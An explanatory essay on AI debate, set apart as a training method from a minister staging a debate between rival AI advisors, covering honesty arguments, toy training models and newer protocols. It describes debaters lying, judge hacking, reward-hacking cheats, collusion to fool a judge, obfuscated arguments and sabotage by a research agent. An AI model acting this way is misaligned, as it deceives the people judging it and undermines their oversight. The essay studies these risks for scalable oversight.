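# AI debate as a training method and as a way for officials to take advice

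## Two ways to use a debate between AI systems

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which of them argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. The hope is that someone who cannot assess an answer alone can still tell which side of an argument about it holds up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider problem, called scalable oversight, as that of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time.

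A debate can also help someone who is not training an AI system. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to approve a movable barrier across a river mouth to keep storm tides out of a city. The minister consults two AI advisors from rival companies. One recommends approval. The other recommends refusal, because a closed barrier would trap rainwater coming down the river and flood the suburbs behind it. Knowing no hydrology, the minister has them debate the question, reads the exchange and decides.

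Officials can nearly do this already. *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) reported in July that the European Parliament was about to open its own AI platform for legislative work, with models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Anyone with access could put the same question to two competing companies' models and show each model the other's answer.

Debate training means training AI systems by having them argue before a judge and rewarding whichever wins. The minister's debate is a staged debate, in which the advisors are already trained and the verdict decides what happens to the barrier without changing either of them. The theory that debate favours honesty is about debate training, and how much of it helps the minister depends on what happens to the verdict.

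### The game in five steps

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of the game, which has two debaters and a human judge. Applied to the barrier, it works as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the question: should the minister approve the barrier?
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
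4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and each debater maximizes its probability of winning.

The judge also needs instructions. The sample Irving and colleagues give is to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing".

A good debate narrows to a claim the judge can check. One system might answer the point about trapped rainwater by saying that the design includes pumps, and the other might reply that the pumps move less water than the river carries in a wet winter. The minister can check that reply by comparing two figures. In the 2018 game, the debate ends when one debater resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

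Some of the rules suit training better than advice. In a holiday example from Irving and colleagues, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even though Hawaii might be the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They concede that this is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. They accept it because they care about how debaters behave at the end of training, when each already opens with its best answer. A minister, however, wants to hear the better plan even if it comes late, as when an advisor drops the barrier halfway through and proposes higher river walls.

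Step 2 also lets debaters choose what to argue for. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage over a courtroom, since the game neither requires nor rewards defending a falsehood. Experimenters often assign sides instead. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two debaters running on OpenAI's GPT-4o argued "true" and "false" about the same claim for three rounds before a human judge, so one of them always had the wrong side. Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in a small experiment with images. Their reason was that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play well would end up honest. A minister who assigns sides gets a case for the barrier and a case against it, but doesn't learn what each advisor would have recommended if free to choose.

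The minister can carry out the first four steps in an afternoon. Step 5 describes what the debaters are optimizing for, which an organizer cannot determine just by giving instructions. If the minister tells the advisors to "try to win", they will probably produce something that looks like trying, but how hard and how skilfully they argue still depends on how each company trained them earlier, for its own purposes.

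### Where the verdict goes

Debate training uses reinforcement learning to make step 5 approximately true. A model produces several responses to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Many rounds of this change how the model typically responds. In one round, four attempts at the barrier question might earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so a simple algorithm would make the first attempt more probable and the last less probable, and leave the middle two roughly unchanged.

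In debate training, a judge determines the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a version of this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. A proposer writes a solution, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge model reads both and votes eight times. If *r* is the fraction of votes for the proposer, the proposer's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards sum to one rather than zero, but the conflict of interest is the same as in a zero-sum game. The judge's weights stay fixed throughout.

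Both debaters in that experiment are the same model under different prompts, and the responses from both roles update one set of weights. This is self-play, training in which a model competes against copies of itself. It had already produced very strong players of Go and chess when Irving and colleagues wrote. They liked it because the task gets steadily harder as the opponent improves, and because two copies of one model are about equally strong, whereas a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. The minister's advisors come from different companies, so they may not be well matched.

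People are too slow to judge every debate in a training run. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training a model on human verdicts to predict how people would judge, and letting it judge most of the debates.

Training aims at an equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. If a debater could still win more often by arguing differently, further training should push it that way. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but no theorem shows that real systems will do this. In its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI called debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals" and said that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements.

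A system trained by debate does not need to debate once training is over. Irving and colleagues call alignment, or making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and preferences, "a training-time problem", because a system's behaviour and incentives are difficult to repair afterwards. When people use the system, they write, "it suffices to stop after step 2", which is when the system answers the user's question. No opponent is needed, although the system could simulate a debate privately to strengthen its answer. The Google DeepMind team takes the same approach. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. They do not mind if the critic lies during training, as long as the pressure makes that first response more correct and better aligned.

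None of this training happens when a minister uses a debate to take advice. The verdict informs a decision about a barrier, but it doesn't lower the losing advisor's reward or change its weights. The advisor may respond to its opponent during the conversation, and may even concede, but the next ministry to consult it will be using the same system as before.

A debate counts as training if its verdict is used to update the system, and that can happen after the system has gone into service. Buhl and colleagues rely on this when they imagine an AI research agent inside an AI company. The agent first goes through debate training, then continues to train on its own outputs while it is in use (online training), so that its error rate does not gradually rise as its work changes. If the minister's advisors sent every transcript and verdict back to their makers for the same purpose, the staged debates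 would also become part of debate training. A single consultation would still change the advisors very little, because training works through large numbers of verdicts.

The difference also changes how much harm a bad verdict does. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. For example, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that their critic wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge must reject the solution. In training, each such win makes the model more likely to use the trick again. In a staged debate, the trick can mislead the minister about one barrier, but winning does not reinforce it. However, an advisor may already have learned such tricks in earlier training, and being wrong about even one barrier is serious.

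Many people in technical AI safety know the general idea of debate between AI systems but don't realize that the original proposal was about training. The mistake is easy to make, because OpenAI's own announcement compared the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury, which listens in order to decide one case, much as the minister does. According to Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, most public empirical work also treats debate as a method of evaluation, even though AI companies are increasingly likely to train against protocols like it. Theorists still treat debate as a training method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, presents it as a way to supply accurate supervision for training.

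### Four combinations

Training by debate and having AI systems debate when a minister asks for advice are separate choices, so a minister might get advice in four ways.

| | The minister stages a debate | The minister reads one answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used debate training | Two debate-trained systems argue over the barrier, and the verdict settles this decision only. | One debate-trained advisor gives its answer and no opponent appears, as the 2018 proposal intends. |
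| The developer used other training | The rival companies' advisors argue over the barrier, although no earlier debate verdicts shaped them. | An ordinary AI advisor gives its recommendation, as most AI systems do today. |

Researchers have studied both kinds of debater. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates, then measured how accurately a judge model answered questions after reading them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used finished models and had the stronger ones debate before weaker judges. The minister's situation is closer to the second experiment, and a good result from the first does not automatically apply to it. A finding that debate training improves a system's first answers also does not show that an official would learn anything from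 watching two systems argue.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a company worried about its system misbehaving could train it by debate and then sometimes run the full debate during use to catch bad behaviour. They put the training first because a debate is informative only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and two systems that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

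Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In the barrier case, an aide would tell a single advisor to argue for approval, and the minister would hear only that argument. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's ratings of a system's answers determine its reward. The consultant has a 50 per cent chance of having to argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time.

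That makes consultancy a harsher condition than ordinary advice. When a minister simply asks an AI advisor a question, it will give the answer its training makes most likely, and on many questions that answer is right much more than half the time. If debate beats consultancy in an experiment, this shows that an opponent helps when the speaker may have been assigned a false answer to defend. It doesn't show whether debate also beats asking a good advisor, which is the more useful comparison for the minister.

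### Discussion followed by a vote

A separate line of research is called "multi-agent debate", and its results are easy to misapply here. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Several models answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own for a set number of rounds, and the most common final answer wins. The models have no judge to persuade, and none gains from another's defeat. Some versions stop when the models reach consensus, and some weight each vote by the model's stated confidence (*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, 2025).

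Choi and colleagues tested how much discussion contributes by running five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven standard tests. A single copy averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of discussion averaged 73.8 per cent, and a majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9 per cent.

Their explanation is a short piece of probability. Suppose each model spreads a total weight *S* of belief over the possible answers and puts a share *p* of it on the correct one. It reads *n* answers from models that hold the same belief, and on average *np* of those are correct. If it adds what it has read to what it already believed, its new share on the correct answer is, on average,

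(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

In the idealized case, discussion changes individual models' answers but does not, on average, make them more accurate. Real models do not revise their answers so neatly, and Choi and colleagues got better results when they gave correct answers more influence over the revisions.

This result is relevant to an official who tells the two advisors to talk until they agree and then adopts their answer. It does not show that a staged debate is useless to the minister, because the models in the calculation treat one another's answers as votes, whereas the minister reads the reasons and can check whether the pumps keep up with the river.

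Tools for policymakers can combine features of both. *KITA AI* (2026) has several AI agents debate a policy scenario, maps their arguments as a graph, and produces a report in which the resulting proposals are interpreted through each participant's values. As in a staged debate, the arguments are meant to inform a policymaker, but the policymaker receives a range of proposals and still has to choose among them.

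## How training on debate is meant to reward honesty

The case for debate training rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose an advisor falsely tells the minister that the barrier's pumps can keep up with the river. The advisor then has to keep that story consistent with the pump specifications, the rainfall records and anything else the opponent brings up. The opponent only has to find one place where the story fails and show it to the judge. If that is usually easier than hiding the failure, liars will lose more debates than they win, and training that rewards winning will make lying rarer.

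Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some judges and questions and not for others. Where it does hold, they hope for three more things:

- At every equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to be honest and look for details that the other has missed.
- Self-play or a similar training method can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there.
- Debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

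The hope that debate training won't make models less capable matters because companies are less likely to adopt a safety method that weakens their products. Irving and colleagues worry that a model may need extra capacity to know an answer and also argue for it. But looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and a strong enough model might do it without being told to.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) supported its central claim with a small experiment on images. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six pixels chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images.

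That result depended on making the liar name its false digit before any pixel was revealed. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to have debaters state their answers before they argue. The programs searched for good moves with full access to the judge and did not learn from one game to the next, so the experiment tested whether strong play favours honesty, but not whether training would produce such play.

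### A lie about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a counting problem. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and has time to test one number, but not all sixteen.

1. Alice has to divide the total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The two claims must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false.
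2. Bob says that the claim about 9 to 16 is false. Alice divides it again, into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob picks 13 to 16. Alice claims one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob picks 15 and 16. Alice now has to say which of them is prime, and chooses 15.
5. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

Alice could have put the error somewhere else but could not have avoided it, because if a total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. If Alice had said six and divided it correctly each time, Bob would have found nothing to attack. Alice's best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

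The method saves the judge more work as the range grows, since doubling the range adds only one step. For a range of about a billion numbers, Bob needs 30 choices to get down to a single number, and the judge needs about 30 additions and one test. The judge sees only a tiny part of the full count, but that part is good evidence about the rest because Bob was free to attack any part and had a strong incentive to pick a false one. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a novice who cannot tell whether a professional's move is good can still count the score at the end.

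The debaters work much harder than the judge, since Bob has to know which half is false. In the 2018 version, the honest side may need an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces games in which an honest debater with limited computing power beats a liar with unlimited computing power. The paper presents this as a mathematical version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

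Few real arguments add up as neatly as a count of primes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has an example closer to the kind of evidence that a minister sees. Suppose both advisors accept that a certain claim about storm barriers is true if most published studies support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the studies support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least one sixth of the whole literature. Bob picks one of Alice's supposedly favourable studies at random and checks it. The chance that it is one of the misdescribed ones is at least

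(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Even if Alice's lies are caught only one time in four, she earns more over many debates by being honest, because she would then never be caught. Ten independent checks would have about a 94 per cent chance of exposing a lie at least once.

Sampling fails if Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, because a single misdescribed study could reverse the majority and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules of that protocol therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends on too narrow a margin. This seems reasonable for public decisions too, since the case for a barrier is weak if an error in one study out of 99 would overturn it.

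### Why the theorem is an analogy

Irving and colleagues generalize the prime-number example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that always finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They then ask which yes-or-no questions *H* can settle with different amounts of help.

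| What the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The judge accepts it unaided | P |
| One statement from Alice | Some statement makes the judge accept | NP |
| A statement from Alice and a reply from Bob | Some statement makes the judge accept whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | Alice can make the judge accept however Bob plays | PSPACE |

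In symbols, the answer in the third row is yes if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, meaning that for question *q* Alice has a statement *x* that wins against every reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below a given number is one example. A 30-digit binary number is short, but about a billion numbers lie below it, and a program can test them one at a time while storing only the running total. Finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is another example. Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate before some polynomial-time judge gives the right answer.

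If a judge can only check one system's answer, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the judge can supervise problems in the class NP. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE, the corresponding class for debate, is far larger, though nobody had proved even that it differs from P when Irving and colleagues wrote. Adding an opponent therefore seems to let the same judge supervise much harder work.

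Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", because they do not expect any practical AI system to solve every problem in PSPACE. But they infer from the theorem that, at least in principle, the judge's feedback need not limit what AI systems can learn. The limits could instead come from the size of the models and from how well developers can train them.

The judge in the theorem has limited time but never makes a mistake. Abram Demski objects to this assumption in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski imagines a person who asks an AI system for the shortest route through several cities and approves any route the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. Giving this person one statement to check doesn't enable them to solve problems in NP, because the system will learn to use those words. A second debater would help such a judge mainly by pointing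 out the error.

In the comments, Rohin Shah defended the analogy as a way to get a sense of how far debate might extend a judge's abilities, and doubted that anyone thought it proved debate safe in messy situations. This reading seems right. The theorem is a reason to think debate training is worth trying, but a minister can learn almost nothing from it about whether to believe the winner of a debate about pumps.

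### Debaters choose what to argue for

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers instead of rewarding one for fooling the judge, because they don't want to train systems explicitly for deception and don't know in advance what fooling a person would mean.

If both advisors recommend refusing the barrier, they can still compete to explain the decision better or to notice a consequence the other missed. One will lose, but neither has to say anything false.

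Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out what this freedom implies when both debaters pick their answers at the same moment. Let *v*(*a*, *b*) be the average payoff, under the best possible arguing, to a debater who answers *a* against an opponent who answers *b*. If chance decides who speaks first and the rules treat both alike, swapping the answers swaps the payoffs:

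*v*(*a*, *b*) = −*v*(*b*, *a*), and so *v*(*a*, *a*) = 0.

Two debaters who give the same answer break even on average. If one answer wins more than half the time against every alternative, both debaters should choose it. The game then favours the truth only if the answer that best withstands argument before the judge is also the accurate one. Kovařík and Carey show that this can fail, for instance when the debate is too short to bring out all the facts the answer depends on.

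Honesty is harder to reward when the players take turns. Demski pointed out that once the first player has given the best answer, the second can win only by finding a plausible lie, so one player always seems to have to lie in a zero-sum game. Demski proposed scoring each statement separately instead. A convincing refutation would earn one point and take two from the other side, so a player would do better to concede than to keep defending a lost position. Shah replied that the first player would still do best by being honest, and that people could use that player's answer. If both answered at once, Shah expected both to be honest. Demski later conceded that the essay gave little argument for preferring the new scoring.

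Irving and colleagues kept the game zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss and each has a reason to expose the other's lies. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but the developer would then need a way to recognize honesty, and the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and share the reward.

Debaters also need a way to say that they don't know. If nobody has measured the river's winter flow, the honest answer may be that the minister cannot yet tell whether the pumps are large enough. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If judges rewarded every admission of ignorance, a debater could give that answer to every question and the debates would be useless.

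Some later versions of debate training don't let debaters choose which answer to defend. The critic in the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, had to attack even correct solutions, and in those cases it could earn its reward only by misleading the judge. A minister who orders one advisor to argue against the barrier creates the same incentive but, unlike the developers, cannot discard the resulting arguments afterwards.

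### What repetition does to a small advantage

Even if the central claim is true, honest debaters may win only slightly more often than liars, but training can still turn that small advantage into a strong habit of honesty. A toy model, much simpler than any real training run, shows how.

Suppose that a debater argues either honestly or dishonestly, and that before a certain judge an honest debater beats a dishonest one 60 per cent of the time. When two honest or two dishonest debaters meet, each wins half the time. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Let *p* be the share of debates in which the model argues honestly. In self-play its opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent is honest with probability *p* too. The average rewards are

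honest: 0.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.1*p*

dishonest: 0.4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.1*p*.

Honest play earns 0.1 more per debate whatever the mix.

The model now needs a rule for learning from these rewards. Arora, Hazan and Kale describe a large family of algorithms that keep a probability for each option, multiply it by a factor that depends on the option's payoff, and rescale the results so that they form a distribution again. In the exponential version, the factor is *e* raised to the power of the reward times a step size. With a step size of 1, the odds of honest play grow by a factor of *e*^0.1, or about 1.105, in each round. If the model starts out honest half the time, then after *t* rounds

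*p* / (1 − *p*) = *e*^(0.1*t*).

Honesty reaches 99 per cent when the odds are 99 to 1, which takes ln(99) ÷ 0.1, or about 46 rounds.

Suppose instead that the judge is slightly less accurate than a coin flip, so that honest debaters win 45 per cent of their debates against dishonest ones. Honest play then receives 0.05 less reward than dishonest play, so its share shrinks.

| Rounds of training | Share of honest play if honesty wins 60% | Share of honest play if honesty wins 45% |
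|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
| 46 | 99% | 9% |
| 92 | 99.99% | 1% |

This movement does not occur when a minister stages a single debate between an honest and a dishonest advisor. The verdict is right 60 per cent of the time with the first judge and 45 per cent of the time with the second.

In this model, training amplifies the judge's tendency to favour honest or dishonest debaters, and the result changes abruptly at the point where honest debaters win exactly half the time. If they win 51 per cent of debates, enough training makes the AI almost always honest, although it takes about 460 rounds to reach 99 per cent honesty. If they win 49 per cent, the same amount of training makes it almost always dishonest. In staged debates, the second judge would give two more wrong verdicts per hundred than the first.

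The minister could also repeat the debate and go with the majority verdict, though this would not make the advisors more honest. If the errors were independent, the majority of eleven debates would be right about 75 per cent of the time with the 60 per cent judge, and about 37 per cent of the time with the 45 per cent judge. But a minister who misunderstands pumps in one debate is likely to misunderstand them in the next ten.

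The exponential rule is an old method for playing repeated games. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* shows that a player using a rule of this family scores almost as well on average, against any opponent, as the best fixed strategy would have. In debate training the score comes from the judge, so this result guarantees that the player will learn to win, and it guarantees honesty only if honest play wins.

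The rule is also connected to reinforcement learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) relates the updates used to train AI systems to replicator dynamics, equations that biologists use to describe how types with above-average success spread through a population. Some standard learning rules turn into these equations as their steps become very small.

Actual training is less regular than the toy model. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, the update to a behaviour depends on how much better than average its reward is and on how often the model tries it. A behaviour that starts out rare therefore grows slowly at first, even if its reward is high. Geodesic applied this to a model that can either do a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8 because some tasks are too hard for it, or cheat, for a reward of 1 every time.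 When both behaviours were equally common at the start, the model learned to cheat. When cheating was rare at the start, the model first learned to do the work faithfully, but with enough further training it switched to cheating.

For debate training, this suggests that an initially honest model might stay honest for a while even if the judge slightly favours lies, and that this delay could be mistaken for success. Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

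A single win rate also hides differences between subjects. Suppose honest debaters win 70 per cent of their debates about engineering and 45 per cent of those about public finance. If the two subjects come up equally often, the overall rate is 57.5 per cent, but a model that can tell them apart could learn a separate habit for each. Under the toy rule, it would be 99 per cent honest about engineering after 23 rounds and 99 per cent dishonest about finance after 92. In the image experiment, successful lies were similarly concentrated on a few digits, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

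### Whether training would find honest play

Training may be easier in the toy model than in real debates, because honest play in the model is the better strategy whatever the opponent does. Against a dishonest opponent, honest play wins 60 per cent of the time and dishonest play wins 50 per cent. Against an honest opponent, the figures are 50 and 40 per cent. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant, and a player can learn it without working out what the opponent will do.

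Recent theoretical work aims to give real debates this property. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater splits a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how probable each one is. The design addresses arguments too tangled for an honest opponent to refute efficiently. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says this design guarantees that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. That paper's newer protocol makes honesty dominant for both debaters on each question, if the problem can be divided into parts without becoming too sensitive to small errors. Its designers expect this to make training much more stable.

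Without a dominant strategy, training might cycle between strategies. In an example Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters learn to be honest and, because neither meets any lies, they gradually forget how to expose them. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can make this less likely by having a model debate its own earlier versions, some of which still lie, but this does not always work.

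The number of possible statements is another obstacle. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat debate as a game that the same two players repeat many times. Each player tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best fixed strategy from the start. If both succeed, their average play over the whole run approaches a form of equilibrium. The standard methods consider every possible move, which is impractical when a move can be any sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the players have a procedure for finding a good reply to whatever the opponent has been doing, and they regard AI models as a natural source of such replies. Their result applies to play averaged over the whole run, whereas a company usually releases one of the last versions of its model.

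Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly studied the debate game and neglected how debaters learn to play it. Even if an honest winning strategy exists, debaters may never find it, because they don't know in advance how the judge decides.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. The proposer states an answer and backs it with one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the opponent replies. If the proposer uses the weak one, the judge adopts the opponent's view. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and replaces any that loses. It has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the opponent always agrees, this combination keeps winning and the mistake is never corrected. If the opponent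 always disagrees, the proposer drops its bad combinations and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

An opponent that always agrees with the proposer is playing optimally by one common mathematical standard, which judges a strategy by its worst case. In the worst case, the proposer always has the truth and the strong argument, so the opponent loses every round whatever it does, and agreeing is as good as any other strategy. Lechner and colleagues recommend judging the opponent only on the debates it could have won. Reinforcement learning rewards average results instead of worst-case ones, so it would normally teach this opponent to disagree. But the example shows that the proposer learns nothing from an opponent that doesn't try to win.

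They also construct a problem in which opposing debaters may be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest further study of training with cooperating debaters. But the cooperating debaters in their proof share the goal of finding the right answer, and debate training is meant for systems that may not have that goal.

Lechner and colleagues' results on faulty judges agree with the toy model. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct answer after each guess, a few corrupted answers usually cause only about that many extra mistakes. In debate the learner sees only the verdict. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which *k* corrupted verdicts lead even cooperating debaters to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number that the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge. These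 are worst cases and may be rare in practice, but a developer whose judge is wrong in 1 per cent of debates cannot assume that the trained system will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

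## What the honesty argument assumes, and what survives after training

After a company trains an AI system through debate, it still has to explain why anyone should rely on that system. Buhl and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, sketched how a company might do this with a safety case. A safety case, a format used in other industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

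The research agent they imagine works inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for about twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked experimental data. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
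2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the agent is in use, further training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Honesty in the sketch means giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts as an error just as a lie does.

### Why most answers should be right

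A company cannot confirm the agent's error rate by comparing its answers with the truth, since debate is meant for questions that people cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, too large to run, in which people judge every branch of a tree containing all possible arguments and counterarguments. A debate follows only one branch, but strong debaters should foresee where the others lead, so the verdict on that branch should match the verdict on the whole tree.

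The honesty argument assumes that debate reproduces the procedure's answers almost exactly and that the procedure is right about most questions. The procedure could be wrong even if the judges were careful. An advisor defending the barrier might use "wet winter" to mean an average one when discussing the pumps and the worst on record when discussing the budget. If judges see only the end of one branch, they will not notice the switch. The procedure may also miss truths that experts recognize from long experience but cannot break down into steps.

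Judges' errors matter most when they are systematic. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over many debates, but training would teach debaters to exploit a consistent bias. In the toy model, for example, dishonesty grew when the judge was slightly worse than a coin flip. The wrong verdicts in the worst cases that Lechner and colleagues constructed are not random, so they do not contradict what Buhl and colleagues expect.

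A company would need evidence both that people judge well and that the model used in their place predicts their judgements well. It could run trial debates on mathematics problems with known answers, but people who judge mathematics fairly may still have biases about other subjects. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get systematically wrong. They expect that showing the human input is good will be one of the hardest parts of the case.

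### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a perfect judge can fail if the honest debater cannot find the lie. In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it with a feasible amount of computation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example with a very large number *x*, the product of two primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does, but he would have to factor *x* to identify it, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that for large enough numbers.

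Bob can only guess where the error is. If Alice splits the claim into ten parts at each of three levels, and hides the error in one part each time, he has one chance in a thousand of finding it. Similarly, an advisor on the barrier might present a flood model with hundreds of assumptions, and the opponent might know from a simple water balance that the result is impossible but be unable to say which assumption is wrong. The minister would then see a detailed case and an opponent who cannot name a mistake in it. Obfuscated arguments also came up in experiments with human debaters.

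Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. An argument for a false conclusion must contain a bad step, and Bob can find it by checking every step, which takes about as much work as an honest Alice needs to write them.

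The method also allows for differences in human judgement. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes a study after estimating a three-quarters chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it clearly flawed. The number of judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small changes in people's judgements cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. But the constants in the published protocol are impractical because even in favourable cases one disputed step could require millions of judgements.

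The main drawback is the work of writing out the argument. An AI programmer would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, including the parts nobody questions. The simpler debates about primes were attractive because Alice only had to explain the part that Bob challenged.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep that advantage. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable the subclaims are, separately and in combination, but does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

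Suppose that a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, and that Alice has hidden one false subclaim where neither debater can find it. Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and the whole claim has no chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides an error in the same way at the next level, his estimate there is off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

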